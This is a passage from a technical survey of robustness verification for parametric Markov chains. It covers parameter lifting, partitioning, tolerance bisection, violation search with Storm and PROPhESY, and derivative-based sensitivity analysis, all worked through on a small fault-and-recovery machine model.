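If the bound is too coarse, the remedy is to split the box and check the pieces separately. In a smaller box, the copies of a parameter have less room to disagree. Suppose the task is to prove that p(1−p)q stays below 0.2. Heck and colleagues first split the range of p at 0.4. The left part passes, but the right part needs three more pieces:

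| Range of p | Lifted maximum | Below 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294 | no |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196 | yes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252 | no |
| 0.4 to 0.47 | 0.47 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.1974 | yes |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.7 = 0.1966 | yes |
| 0.53 to 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.47 × 0.7 = 0.1974 | yes |

The four accepted pieces cover the whole range, so six checks prove the bound. Halving the range 0.4 to 0.6 would have taken nine checks in total, because both halves, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, give 0.21 and need splitting again.

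The number of pieces a proof needs depends on how close the limit is to the true maximum. With the best possible choice of pieces, a limit of 0.2 takes 4 pieces, 0.18 takes 13, 0.176 takes 35, and 0.1751 takes 124. At exactly 0.175 the splitting would never end. The numbers also multiply across parameters, so if each of five shared parameters needs 13 pieces, there are 371,293 boxes to check. The exact problem is hard for this many parameters, and lifting moves the difficulty from the single check to the number of checks. A guarantee with plenty of slack may still need only one check.

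### Parameters that push in one direction

In the last example, raising q always raises the probability of reaching the target, so the worst case has q = 0.7 whatever the value of p. One can therefore set q to 0.7 and split only the range of p. Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019) point out in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* that if the probability is monotonic in k of n+k parameters, verifying the box reduces to verifying a box with n dimensions. Halving the ranges of ten parameters produces 1,024 boxes, but if the probability is monotonic in seven of them, only the other three ranges need halving, which produces eight boxes. The machine is monotonic in both parameters, so checking a single corner proves the guarantee for the whole box.

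Deciding whether the probability is monotonic in a parameter is as hard as parameter synthesis itself, so Spel and colleagues use a faster test that may be inconclusive. When it does give an answer, it shows whether the probability increases or decreases as that parameter grows.

Comparing states can show monotonicity. Suppose a state leads to a with probability x and to b with probability 1−x, so that raising x shifts probability from b to a. If the chance of reaching the target from a is never less than from b, this shift cannot lower the result. If the same holds at every state where x occurs, the result never falls as x rises. In the machine, raising x shifts probability from the finished state, from which a crash is impossible, to the fault state, so the crash probability cannot fall. Raising y shifts probability from the crashed state to the work state, so the crash probability cannot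 rise. In the chain for p(1−p)q, raising p shifts probability toward the target at the first state and away from it at the second, so the comparison is inconclusive, even for the range from 0.3 to 0.5, where p(1−p) rises with p.

In *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains*, Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) reduce the general monotonicity question to such comparisons between states. They also use the comparisons to shrink the model, since two states with the same chance of reaching the target at every instantiation can be merged without changing the result. Their implementation looks only for pairs whose equality is easy to establish. It reduced the size of some existing benchmark models, and achieved larger reductions on models they had built for the purpose. It also sped up both monotonicity tests and parameter lifting.

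### Interval Markov chains instead of MDPs

Heck and colleagues removed most of the conditions on the model and the region. Their method, generalized parameter lifting, replaces each transition probability with its range over the box, which produces an interval Markov chain rather than an MDP. In the chain for p(1−p)q, the three transitions have ranges of 0.3 to 0.6, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.7, and the upper bound is again 0.294.

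Linear programming can solve interval chains in polynomial time. Heck and colleagues instead use value iteration, which isn't guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. To find the worst case at a state, value iteration first gives each successor its lowest permitted probability and then distributes the rest, starting with the worst successor. For example, suppose a state has three successors with crash probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the transitions to them have the ranges 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4. The lowest values add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to distribute. The first successor gets 0.4 of this, the most its range allows, and the second gets the other 0.2. The worst-case crash probability is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.19.

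This procedure avoids the 2ᵏ actions that standard lifting uses for a state with k parameters. However, the bound can be looser at such states because the ranges omit the dependencies between transitions.

The change also allows several kinds of input that standard lifting cannot handle:

- Transition probabilities can be arbitrary polynomials, such as p² or p(1−p), as long as one can compute their range over the box.
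- The box may contain instantiations that do not form a Markov chain. If a state chooses among five actions with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, most combinations do not add up to 1. An interval chain considers only those that do.
- Some parameters can be restricted to 0 or 1. Such a parameter can represent a design decision, for example whether a system includes a backup component, and one check can then cover many designs.
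- The region does not have to be graph-preserving.

The last extension takes extra work because value iteration might converge to a wrong result. Suppose both x and y range from 0.9 to 1 in the machine. At x = 1 and y = 1, the machine alternates between work and fault forever, and the crash probability equations become w = f and f = w, which any number satisfies. An end component is a set of states that the model can never leave under some choice of probabilities. Heck and colleagues collapse each end component into a single state and add the option of staying there forever, so the equations have only one solution. The resulting crash probability for this box ranges from 0 to 1, which is correct because of the jump at x = 1, y = 1 described earlier.

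### Merging steps that share a parameter

Arbitrary polynomials make it possible to remove some of the sharing before lifting. In the chain for p(1−p)q, one can merge the first two steps into a single transition of probability p(1−p). For p between 0.3 and 0.6, this product ranges from 0.21 to 0.25. The lifted maximum is now 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which is exact, and one check replaces the six above.

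The big-step transformation of Heck and colleagues does this throughout a model. It finds cycle-free groups of states whose transitions depend on only one parameter, and replaces the paths through each group with direct transitions. It also groups transitions that have a common factor, which moves a parametric choice ahead of a fixed one. Their example is a commuter who takes the bike with probability p and the bus otherwise. The bus is on time 40% of the time. If the bike is on time only when the wind is favourable, which happens on half of all days, the chance of arriving on time is 0.4 + 0.1p, so it is never below 0.4. If the model determines the wind first, p occurs at two states, and lifting lets the commuter take the bus on every favourable day and the bike on every unfavourable one, which gives a lower bound of 0.2. If the model chooses between bike and bus first, p occurs only once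 and the bound is 0.4.

Taken to its limit, this merging would produce the full solution function, with the size problems described earlier. The big-step transformation stops well short of that because it merges only transitions over a single parameter and leaves cycles alone. It also never changes the order in which different parameters occur along a path. In one example with two parameters, one order gives bounds of 0.22 and 0.66 for a certain box and the other gives tighter bounds of 0.33 and 0.55, but for a second box the first order gives the tighter bounds. Heck and colleagues prove that, with these restrictions, the transformation never loosens a bound.

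### Measured gains and slowdowns

Heck and colleagues built both techniques into Storm and ran them on a single core of an AMD Ryzen 5965WX, with limits of one hour and 32 GB of memory. They used five boxes per model, some of them not graph-preserving. To make the tasks difficult, they first searched each box for its worst instantiation by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that makes the result worse. They then set a bound 10%, 1%, 0.01% or 0.001% beyond the value they had found and tried to prove that the bound held throughout the box.

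The table shows results for the smallest margin. The models refuel and nrp come from planning problems in which the decision-maker has incomplete information. The brp model describes a file transfer protocol that resends lost packets a limited number of times. The box column gives the range of each parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Box | Boxes checked without big-step | with | Time without | with |
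|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuel | 18 | 10⁻⁶ to 1−10⁻⁶ | 2,288,977 | 1 | 256 s | 0.02 s |
| nrp | 100 | 0.1 to 0.9 | out of memory | 1 | – | 1.0 s |
| Herman, 9 processes | 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 54,551 | 18,971 | 302 s | 117 s |
| NAND, K=10, N=5 | 2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 97,753 | 57 | 101 s | 20 s |
| NAND, K=25, N=5 | 2 | 0 to 0.8 | 289 | 69 | 2.2 s | 519 s |
| brp, smallest version | 4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | out of memory | out of memory | – | – |

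The transformation helps most where one parameter occurs many times along the same paths. The nrp model with 100 parameters took one check, whereas the 2022 survey by Jansen and colleagues had put the practical limit of lifting at roughly 15 parameters. The transformation made no difference on the brp model, where four parameters were already too many. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible unless one also knows how they recur in the model.

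Merging the steps of the NAND circuit creates transition probabilities that are polynomials with hundreds of terms, and finding the range of such a polynomial over a box is slow. When the original method needed only 289 boxes, the transformation took far more time than it saved. The detailed tables also contain a few small increases in the number of boxes after the transformation, for example from 15,697 to 15,817, contrary to the claim in the paper's discussion that the number never grows.

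On the brp model, the margin between the worst case and the limit matters more than either technique. For the version in the table, a 10% margin took 1,185 boxes and 0.2 seconds, and a 1% margin took 27,709 boxes and 3 seconds. With a 0.01% margin, the tool ran out of memory. It is therefore often quick to check whether a guarantee holds under moderate errors in the probabilities, as long as the worst case in the box is not close to the limit.

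Using interval chains makes each check somewhat slower. On models that both methods can handle, generalized lifting without the transformation took 1.46 times as long as standard lifting on average, with a median of 1.37, counting only runs of more than a second. One grid model took 38 seconds instead of 11, and Heck and colleagues did not investigate why.

Generalized lifting has a large advantage over standard lifting for states with many parameters. In a model built to test this, one state has n successors, and n−1 parameters determine their probabilities. Standard lifting took 126 seconds for n = 23, where it creates about 4.2 million actions, and ran out of memory from n = 24 onward. Generalized lifting took less than a second for every n up to 32. In another test, 16 parameters with values 0 or 1 described the structure of a power controller and two ordinary parameters described its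 workload. Generalized lifting verified all 65,536 controllers together in 0.62 seconds, using 128 boxes, while checking them one by one took 699 seconds.

### Rounding, stopping early and exact checks

The theorem behind lifting is about exact probabilities, but the tools compute approximate ones. Quatmann and colleagues and Heck and colleagues both solved their lifted models by value iteration with a precision of 10⁻⁶. Value iteration commonly stops when an update changes the values by less than the chosen precision, but the result can still differ from the true value by more than that.

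Suppose that a component repeats an operation until it either succeeds or crashes. Each attempt crashes with probability 0.00000003 and succeeds with probability 0.00000097, so the probability of an eventual crash is 0.03. Value iteration starts at zero, and the first update raises the value to 0.00000003. This change is below the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the procedure stops and reports a crash probability of almost zero. A rule based on relative change gives a better estimate, but it still stops at about 0.015. With either rule, the tool would accept a limit of 0.02 that the component violates.

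Value iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the worst-case probability. For an "at most" guarantee, this can cause a false acceptance, which is the dangerous error, but not a false rejection. A region is rejected only if its lowest probability exceeds the limit, and if an underestimate exceeds the limit, so does the true value.

One way to avoid the problem is to run a second iteration from above, starting at 1, and stop only when the two iterations' values are close. The true value lies between them, apart from rounding errors. End components can prevent the upper iteration from coming down to the true value, so one has to collapse them first, as generalized lifting does. Another option is to solve the lifted model in exact fractions, but each operation then takes longer.

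It can be cheaper to check a result than to compute it exactly. For the machine and the box of radius 0.03, take 0.0191 as a proposed upper bound on the crash probability from the work state and 0.1467 as one from the fault state. Exact arithmetic confirms that neither bound is violated by any action:

- From the work state, the crash probability is at most 0.13 × 0.1467 = 0.019071, which is below 0.0191.
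- From the fault state, it is at most 0.87 × 0.0191 + 0.13 = 0.146617, which is below 0.1467.

The other two actions give lower values. These inequalities prove the bound by induction on the number of steps. The probability of a crash within zero steps is zero at both states, and if the bounds hold for n steps, the inequalities show that they hold for n+1. The eventual crash probability is the limit of these values, so it is at most 0.0191. The argument does not require x and y to stay the same from one step to the next, so the bound also covers parameters that drift within the box during a run. For a larger model, one can round the output of value iteration up slightly and test one inequality per action. If all the inequalities hold, the rounded values are valid upper bounds, however they were computed.

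In the comparison by Quatmann and colleagues, the fastest configuration of PRISM gave an incorrect result on 8 of 24 test cases. PRISM's region check was unsound because it relied on sampled points. Quatmann and colleagues don't attribute any specific error to rounding, but they describe numerical instability as a well-known problem for the algorithms that lifting relies on.

Small errors matter most when someone wants the largest box that is still safe, because the closer a box is to the true tolerance, the more its acceptance depends on digits that value iteration does not guarantee. At a radius of 0.03, the machine's worst case is about 0.0009 below the limit. At a radius of 0.033, it is 0.019995, only about 0.000005 below the limit.

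## Mapping the safe values and finding the nearest failure

A region check gives one answer for a whole box of parameter values. A tool can repeat the check to map which values are safe, or to find how far a box around the nominal values can grow before the guarantee fails. Other methods search for a single instantiation that breaks the guarantee.

### The partitioning loop

Partitioning cuts a box of parameter values into smaller ones until accepting and rejecting boxes cover a chosen share of it. In the simplest version that Junges and colleagues describe, the tool checks whether a box is accepting, and if not, whether it is rejecting. If it is neither, the tool halves the range of every parameter and puts the pieces in a queue. For the machine, with the box 0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.2, 0.8 ≤ y ≤ 0.95 and the limit of 0.02, the map fills in as follows:

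| Rounds of halving | Width of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Share of the area decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.075 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.0375 | 6 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0.0188 | 12 | 81.3% |
| 4 | 0.0094 | 24 | 90.6% |
| 5 | 0.0047 | 48 | 95.3% |

To reach 95% coverage, the loop examines 185 boxes. The boxes along the failure curve stay undecided however small they get.

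This version wastes many checks. It needs two of them to find out that a box is mixed, and it learns nothing about where the safe and unsafe points lie. The tool PROPhESY adds samples to guide the choice of boxes:

1. Sample. The tool computes the result at a few individual instantiations, either with an ordinary model checker or by evaluating the solution function. It places further samples between safe and unsafe ones, where the failure curve must pass.
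2. Propose. It picks a box whose samples all agree, trying large boxes first, and guesses that the whole box is accepting or rejecting.
3. Verify. It checks the guess by parameter lifting or with an SMT solver.
4. Split on failure. If the check fails, the tool cuts the box into smaller candidates. A solver can also supply a counterexample, which becomes a new sample. Lifting gives little information of this kind.
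5. Stop when the decided boxes reach the target coverage.

Two samples with opposite results are enough to show that a box is mixed, so the tool can split it without a region check. In the two-coin die example, all samples in a large candidate violated the property, but the solver found an instantiation near p = 0.45, q = 0.52 that satisfied it. The next candidates were smaller.

Neighbouring boxes also help the tool guess whether a box is accepting or rejecting. If a box contains only unsafe samples but shares an edge with an accepting box, it can be rejecting only if the failure curve runs exactly along that edge. This is unlikely, so it makes sense to shrink or split the box first. If a box contains no samples, the tool bases its guess on the closest sample or decided box.

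Rounding errors could put a box in the wrong category, so the Storm implementation that Junges and colleagues describe uses approximate arithmetic only for a first answer. Before it classifies a box as accepting or rejecting, it solves the lifted model again in exact fractions, starting from the policy that the approximate calculation found.

### Equal pieces or growing rectangles

Equal splitting halves the ranges regardless of where the samples lie. The resulting boxes have simple bounds, but there are often more of them than necessary. The alternative, growing rectangles, starts at a corner of the parameter space and proposes the largest box that touches this corner and contains samples of only one kind.

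For the machine, the safest corner is x = 0.05, y = 0.95. The largest accepting box at this corner extends to about x = 0.12 and y = 0.851 and covers 31% of the area. If the tool proposed this box, one check would decide more of the area than the first five checks of equal splitting. However, the tool has to estimate the box from samples. An optimistic version extends the box until it meets a sample with the opposite result, while a more cautious version stops at the last sample with the same result.

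Large candidates fail more often, either because the check runs out of time or because the lifted bound is too coarse. A failure can leave awkward fragments. The method also needs equal splitting as a fallback, because growing rectangles never proposes an accepting box if the safe region touches no corner of the parameter space.

Neither strategy was always faster in tests by Junges and colleagues. The strategy of growing rectangles covered the parameter space faster for Herman's protocol with five processes. It also made the solver-based methods much faster for a small NAND circuit with a threshold of 0.1, where the failure curve lies in a corner of the parameter space. It gave no improvement for the same circuit with a threshold of 0.3.

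### Why the boxes multiply

With eight parameters, halving every range produces 256 pieces. A tool can instead halve one range at a time, but then more checks are inconclusive.

Raising coverage also takes more boxes when there are more parameters. With two parameters, the border between safe and unsafe values is a curve, and each halving roughly doubles the number of boxes on it, as in the table above. With n parameters, the border has n−1 dimensions, and each halving multiplies the number of boxes by about 2ⁿ⁻¹, while their total volume still shrinks only by about half. Going from 90% to 95% coverage therefore takes roughly twice as many boxes with two parameters, but about 128 times as many with eight.

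Coverage is also a poor measure of how much of the region near the nominal values has been decided. With eight parameters, a box spanning the middle half of every range has only 1/256, or about 0.4%, of the total volume. A map with 99% coverage could leave this entire box undecided, including the nominal values at its centre.

### Coverage in tests

The table shows results from 2019, when Junges and colleagues gave each method one hour on the server described earlier. The solver used either the solution function or the model's equations, and the last column gives the better result.

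| Model | Parameters | States | Parameter lifting | SMT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman, 5 processes | 1 | 33 | 64% within milliseconds, 66% after an hour | 99% within 15 s |
| Herman, 9 processes | 1 | 513 | 56% after an hour | 0% after an hour |
| NAND, K=2, N=2 | 2 | 178 | 98% in 0.5 s | 98% in 358 s |
| NAND, K=5, N=30 | 2 | 1,697,732 | 98% in 1,861 s | 0% after an hour |
| Network scheduler (smallest) | 8 | 52 | 12% after an hour | 32% after an hour |

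Lifting was clearly the better method on the NAND circuits but the worse one on the small version of Herman's protocol. This is probably because the protocol's single parameter occurs at almost every state where anything is still undecided, so the lifted model has many copies of the parameter that can take different values.

Partitioning can sometimes handle eight parameters. In their 2022 survey, Jansen and colleagues report that it covered 80 to 90% of the parameter space for three Bayesian networks with eight parameters each (win95pts, hailfinder and hepar-2), in about 100 to 1,000 seconds. RWTH Aachen University's *Storm-bn* translates such networks into parametric Markov chains that Storm can analyse.

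A high coverage figure may also just mean that the question was easy. On one model of a failing computer system, lifting covered 100% of the parameter space in 0.01 seconds because every instantiation satisfied the property. Coverage is slow to compute when the border is long and runs through the middle of the parameter space, so results for different models and thresholds aren't directly comparable.

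Older summaries give a rough idea of progress. *PROPhESY* (Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, 2015) reported that its solver-based method could classify over 90% of the parameter space within a minute for many benchmarks. *Tweaking The Odds*, an abstract by Katoen from around 2017, reported that the exact approach could in practice handle models with up to a few million states and two or three parameters, while lifting could handle about ten million states and four or five parameters.

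### From region checks to a tolerance

Finding a tolerance takes much less work than mapping the safe values, because only the box around the nominal values matters. Bisection finds the tolerance by testing a box of one radius, then a larger one if the box passed or a smaller one if it failed. Each test halves the interval that contains the answer.

For the machine, the radius must be below 0.1, since at 0.1 the box would include x = 0 and y = 1. Bisection therefore starts in the middle, at 0.05:

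| Radius | Worst corner | Crash probability there | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | x = 0.15, y = 0.85 | 0.0258 | no |
| 0.025 | x = 0.125, y = 0.875 | 0.0175 | yes |
| 0.0375 | x = 0.1375, y = 0.8625 | 0.0215 | no |
| 0.03125 | x = 0.13125, y = 0.86875 | 0.0194 | yes |

After four checks, the tolerance must lie between 0.03125 and 0.0375, and six more would narrow the interval to a width of 0.0001. The exact value is about 0.0330. The map with two rounds of halving takes 17 boxes and shows only that the tolerance is between 0.025, the distance to the nearest undecided box, and 0.0625, the distance to the nearest rejecting box.

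Bisection works because the boxes are nested, so if a box is accepting, every smaller box inside it is too. If lifting cannot settle a box and splitting it takes too long, one can treat the box as failed and continue with a smaller radius. The largest accepted radius is still a valid tolerance, though the true tolerance may be larger.

Only the corner with the highest x and the lowest y limits the size of the square. The box 0.001 ≤ x ≤ 0.133, 0.867 ≤ y ≤ 0.999 has the same worst corner as the square of radius 0.033, so it is also accepting, though its area is about four times as large. For a monotonic model, extending the box in the harmless directions after bisection is therefore worthwhile.

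### Absolute and relative deviations

The radius in these checks is an absolute deviation, the same for every parameter. A relative deviation allows each probability to change by the same percentage. In the machine, both failure probabilities (x for a fault and 1−y for not recovering) are nominally 0.1, so the absolute tolerance of 0.033 corresponds to the 33% relative tolerance found earlier.

The two measures diverge when the nominal values differ in size. Suppose a second machine faults half the time but recovers from 99% of its faults, which gives a crash probability of 0.0099. Its absolute tolerance is 0.0096. Within that distance, the chance of not recovering can nearly double, from 0.01 to 0.0196, while the chance of a fault can grow by only 2%. If deviations are measured relatively, both can grow by 24%, to about 0.62 for a fault and 0.0124 for not recovering. The relative figure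 is more informative if both estimates have the same percentage uncertainty.

A percentage tolerance depends on whether it applies to a probability or its complement. For the first machine, the tolerance is 33% if the percentages apply to x and 1−y, but only 7.6% if they apply to x and y, as in the earlier table. Lowering y from 0.9 by 7.6% subtracts 0.068, which raises the chance of not recovering from 0.1 to 0.168. Odds avoid this problem because the odds of success are the inverse of the odds of failure. The machine's guarantee holds as long as the odds of a fault and the odds of not recovering are each at most 38% higher than their nominal 1 to 9.

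### Searching for a violation

The search for a violation is a feasibility problem, with the property negated. It needs only one point, so it scales to far more parameters than verification. Three methods are common:

- Particle swarm optimisation evaluates a group of instantiations and repeatedly moves each one towards the best points found so far. According to Jansen and colleagues, such methods can handle millions of states, but their efficiency is limited beyond roughly ten parameters.
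- Sequential convex programming replaces the model's equations with a simpler problem that is accurate near the current guess, solves it, and repeats the process from the new point.
- Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that makes the result worse.

The machine's equations, w = xf and f = yw + 1−y, are difficult for an optimiser because they multiply unknowns together. A common form of sequential convex programming replaces each product with a linear approximation around the current guess, and limits the size of each step because the approximation gets worse with distance. With steps of at most 0.04 from the nominal values, the highest crash probability in the simplified problem is 0.0202, at x = 0.14, y = 0.86. Model checking at this point gives a true value of 0.0223, so the guarantee fails there and the search can stop.

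In a web overview whose newest references date from 2022, Junges calls sequential convex programming the state of the art for feasibility and gives gradient descent as an alternative. The number of parameters that convex methods can handle has grown quickly. Around 2017, Katoen described an early version, based on geometric programming, as apparently scalable to tens of parameters. A 2018 paper on the subject has "A Tale of 1001 Parameters" in its title, and by the 2022 survey the number was in the thousands.

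A search that finds no violation does not prove that the guarantee holds, because it may have stopped at a point where every small step improves the result, even though a worse point exists elsewhere. A violation, however, puts an upper limit on the tolerance. The point x = 0.14, y = 0.86 shows that the machine's absolute tolerance is below 0.04, and the last accepted box in the bisection shows that it is at least 0.03125. If lifting is too coarse to give an exact answer for a model, two such bounds may be the best result available.

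Moving a violating point towards the nominal values until the guarantee holds again can lower the upper limit on the tolerance. Each step tests a single point, so ordinary model checking is enough. The improvement depends on the direction. A straight line from x = 0.14, y = 0.86 to the nominal values crosses the failure curve at a distance of 0.033, which is the true tolerance. A line from x = 0.2, y = 0.9 crosses the curve at x = 0.169, which lowers the limit only to 0.069. It is therefore worth starting from several violations.

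### The smallest change that reverses the verdict

The tolerance is the distance to the nearest violation. Finding it is the reverse of model repair, an older problem in which one changes some probabilities of a model that violates a property so that the model satisfies it. Bartocci and colleagues introduced model repair in 2011. According to Junges and colleagues, repair becomes parameter synthesis once one adds parameters to the probabilities that may change. Later work added a greedy method and methods based on simulation.

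For example, a machine with fault probability x = 0.2 and recovery probability y = 0.8 crashes with probability 0.0476. An engineer could reduce this to 0.02 by raising y to 0.9184, lowering x to 0.0925, or raising y and lowering x by 0.067 each. The best repair depends on what each change costs. Similarly, the right tolerance depends on which errors in the probabilities are plausible.

In Bayesian networks, the same problem is called parameter tuning. *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of minimal tuning, one that limits how much the parameters change and one that limits the distance between the joint probability distributions before and after the change. The difference matters for parameters that are rarely used. If a machine almost never faults, even a large change in its chance of recovery barely affects the overall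 distribution of its runs.

*Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023), by Salmani and Katoen, uses parameter lifting to find a small change that makes a network satisfy a constraint. If the constraint already holds at the initial values, no change is needed. Otherwise, the method works as follows:

1. It draws a region around the initial values, with a bound ε on the distance.
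2. It partitions this region and looks for boxes in which every instantiation satisfies the constraint. If it finds none, it expands the region.
3. In each box that satisfies the constraint, it finds the point closest to the initial values, and then picks the closest of these points.

The last step takes little computation, with running time proportional to k·n for k boxes and n parameters. The closest point in a box keeps each parameter at its initial value if the box allows it and otherwise moves it to the nearer end of its range. The distance measures that the method supports include the CD distance, named after Chan and Darwiche, which compares two distributions by the ratios of their probabilities. For a single probability and its complement, it equals the change in the logarithm of the odds.

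Negating the property lets the method search for the nearest failure of a guarantee. For the machine, it would find no violation within a radius of 0.025 but would find one within 0.05. If the partition contained the rejecting box 0.14 ≤ x ≤ 0.15, 0.85 ≤ y ≤ 0.86, the closest point in that box would be x = 0.14, y = 0.86. Closer violations exist, but they lie in boxes that a coarse partition leaves undecided. A finer partition reduces this error in the distance to the nearest failure.

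### Running the tools

The documentation of Storm covers these tasks under a separate program, `storm-pars`, which requires the user to choose a mode. For the machine, using the model file shown earlier, the following command checks the box of radius 0.03:

```
storm-pars --mode verification --prism machine.pm \
  --prop 'P<=0.02 [F s=3]' \
  --region "0.07 <= x <= 0.13, 0.87 <= y <= 0.93"
```

Replacing `verification` with `partitioning` produces a map, which in the documented example stops at 95% coverage. In `feasibility` mode, Storm can search for the worst case in a region:

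```
storm-pars --mode feasibility --feasibility:method pla \
  --prism machine.pm --prop 'P=? [F s=3]' --direction max \
  --region "0.06 <= x <= 0.14, 0.86 <= y <= 0.94" \
  --guarantee 0.0001 abs
```

The method `pla` is parameter lifting, and the last option requires a result within 0.0001 of the true maximum. For this box, the maximum is 0.0223, so the point Storm returns must violate the guarantee. If the reported value were 0.0199 or less, the same call would prove the guarantee for the box. The other method, `gd` (gradient descent), does not accept a region, so it may return a violation far from the nominal values.

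A short Python script can use the verification command for bisection:

```python
import subprocess

def accepting(r):
    region = (f"{0.1-r:.12f} <= x <= {0.1+r:.12f}, "
              f"{0.9-r:.12f} <= y <= {0.9+r:.12f}")
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["storm-pars", "--mode", "verification",
         "--prism", "machine.pm", "--prop", "P<=0.02 [F s=3]",
         "--region", region], capture_output=True, text=True)
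    return "Formula is satisfied by all" in result.stdout

low, high = 0.0, 0.1
while high - low > 0.0001:
    middle = (low + high) / 2
    if accepting(middle):
        low = middle
    else:
        high = middle
print(low, high)
```

If every check gives the right answer, the script stops after ten calls with bounds of about 0.0330 and 0.0331. The script relies on the wording of Storm's output, which the documentation shows for a development version from November 2023. The project's website lists a newer release, version 1.13.0, from 16 May 2026, so it is worth checking the wording before running the script.

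PROPhESY offers the sampling-based loop as a Python library, a command-line program and a prototype web service. It can call several SMT solvers and includes particle swarm and convex optimisation. In the 2015 version, users could draw regions as polygons in the web interface and have a solver verify them, which helps when rectangles fit a diagonal border badly. Storm's documentation recommends its Python interface over the command line for more flexible partitioning.

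A partitioning run can report no violations even when some exist in the area it leaves undecided. Storm's documentation includes a map for a small file transfer protocol with two unreliable channels, which deliver a message with probabilities pK and pL between 0.1 and 0.9. The property is that the transfer fails with probability at most 0.99. The map marks 95.3% of the area as satisfying the property, 0% as violating it and 4.7% as unknown. The model is simple enough to check by hand. The sender makes up to five attempts for each of two parts of the file, so the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − (1 − pK·pL)⁵)², which is 0.998 when both channels are at their worst. Violations make up about 0.7% of the area, all within the part marked unknown.

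## Which probabilities matter most: derivatives and perturbation bounds

A tolerance limits how far all the probabilities in a model can move, but an engineer with time to measure only one of them more carefully also needs to know which to choose. The usual guide is the derivative of the result with respect to each parameter. Derivatives take much less computation than region checks and remain practical with thousands of parameters, but they describe only small changes around the nominal values.

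### Derivatives from the model's equations

Computing a derivative does not require the solution function. The machine's equations are w = xf and f = yw + 1−y, and at the nominal values they give w = 0.0110 and f = 0.1099. Differentiating both with respect to x gives

w′ = f + xf′ and f′ = yw′.

Since f is known, these are two linear equations in w′ and f′, and solving them gives w′ = 0.1099/0.91, or about 0.121. Differentiating with respect to y instead gives w′ = xf′ and f′ = w − 1 + yw′, so w′ is about −0.109. The crash probability therefore rises by about 0.0012 if the fault probability rises by 0.01, and by about 0.0011 if the recovery probability falls by 0.01.

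The same steps work for any chain. Solving one system of equations gives the values at all states, and solving one more per parameter gives the derivatives. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) describes this method for models with expected costs, where the equations have the same form.

All of these systems have the same coefficients and differ only in their constant terms, so a single extra solve can replace them. It computes the expected number of visits to each state, which in the machine is 1.099 for the work state and 0.1099 for the fault state. Raising x shifts probability at the work state from finishing, where the chance of a crash is 0, to a fault, where it is 0.1099. Multiplying the difference by the number of visits gives the derivative, 1.099 × 0.1099 = 0.121. Raising y shifts probability at the fault state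 from a crash, where the chance of a crash is 1, to the work state, where it is 0.0110, so the derivative is 0.1099 × (0.0110 − 1) = −0.109. If a parameter occurs at several states, its derivative is the sum of the products for those states. A large derivative means that the model often reaches the states where the parameter occurs, or that the outcomes there differ a lot, or both.

### The linear estimate of a tolerance

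The machine's nominal crash probability is 0.00901 below the limit. If x rises and y falls by the same amount r, the increase estimated from the derivatives is (0.121 + 0.109)r, which would bring the crash probability to the limit at r = 0.039. It actually reaches the limit at r = 0.033. At r = 0.039 the crash probability is 0.022, so anyone who relied on the estimate would accept a model that violates the guarantee.

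The estimate is too high because it uses the nominal visit counts. The exact change in the crash probability is the same sum of products, but with the visit counts of the changed model. At x = 0.14, y = 0.86, the machine enters the fault state 0.159 times on average instead of 0.110, so a lower chance of recovery raises the crash probability by more than the derivative at the nominal values predicts.

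Second derivatives capture most of this interaction:

| What may vary | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate | True tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x alone | 0.0746 | 0.0698 | 0.0695 |
| y alone | 0.0829 | 0.0837 | 0.0837 |
| both, each by up to the same amount | 0.0393 | 0.0331 | 0.0330 |

The linear estimate is too high for x and too low for y, so the direction of its error is unpredictable. The quadratic estimate is much closer, but it still errs slightly in the unsafe direction for both parameters together.

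Derivatives can certify a tolerance only if we can bound them throughout the region. Within a radius of 0.029, the machine's two derivatives never exceed 0.164 and 0.146 in absolute value, which sum to 0.310. The crash probability can therefore rise by at most 0.029 × 0.310 = 0.0090, which is just within the slack and so proves a tolerance of 0.029. In a large model, bounding the derivatives over a whole box is itself a hard problem.

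### Condition numbers

Perturbation analysis is the study of how much a result can change if the model changes by a given distance. Su and Rosenblum applied it to reachability probabilities in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013). Their parameter is the whole list of transition probabilities at a state, and they measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. The condition number is the largest change in the result per unit of distance, in the limit of very small changes.

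The condition number is half the difference between the largest and smallest derivatives of the result with respect to the probabilities in the list. The difference is halved because moving an amount δ from one successor to another changes two entries by δ each, which is a distance of 2δ. For the machine, the condition numbers are 0.060 at the work state and 0.054 at the fault state, each half the size of the corresponding derivative. If several states change, the predicted bound is the sum of each state's condition number times its distance.

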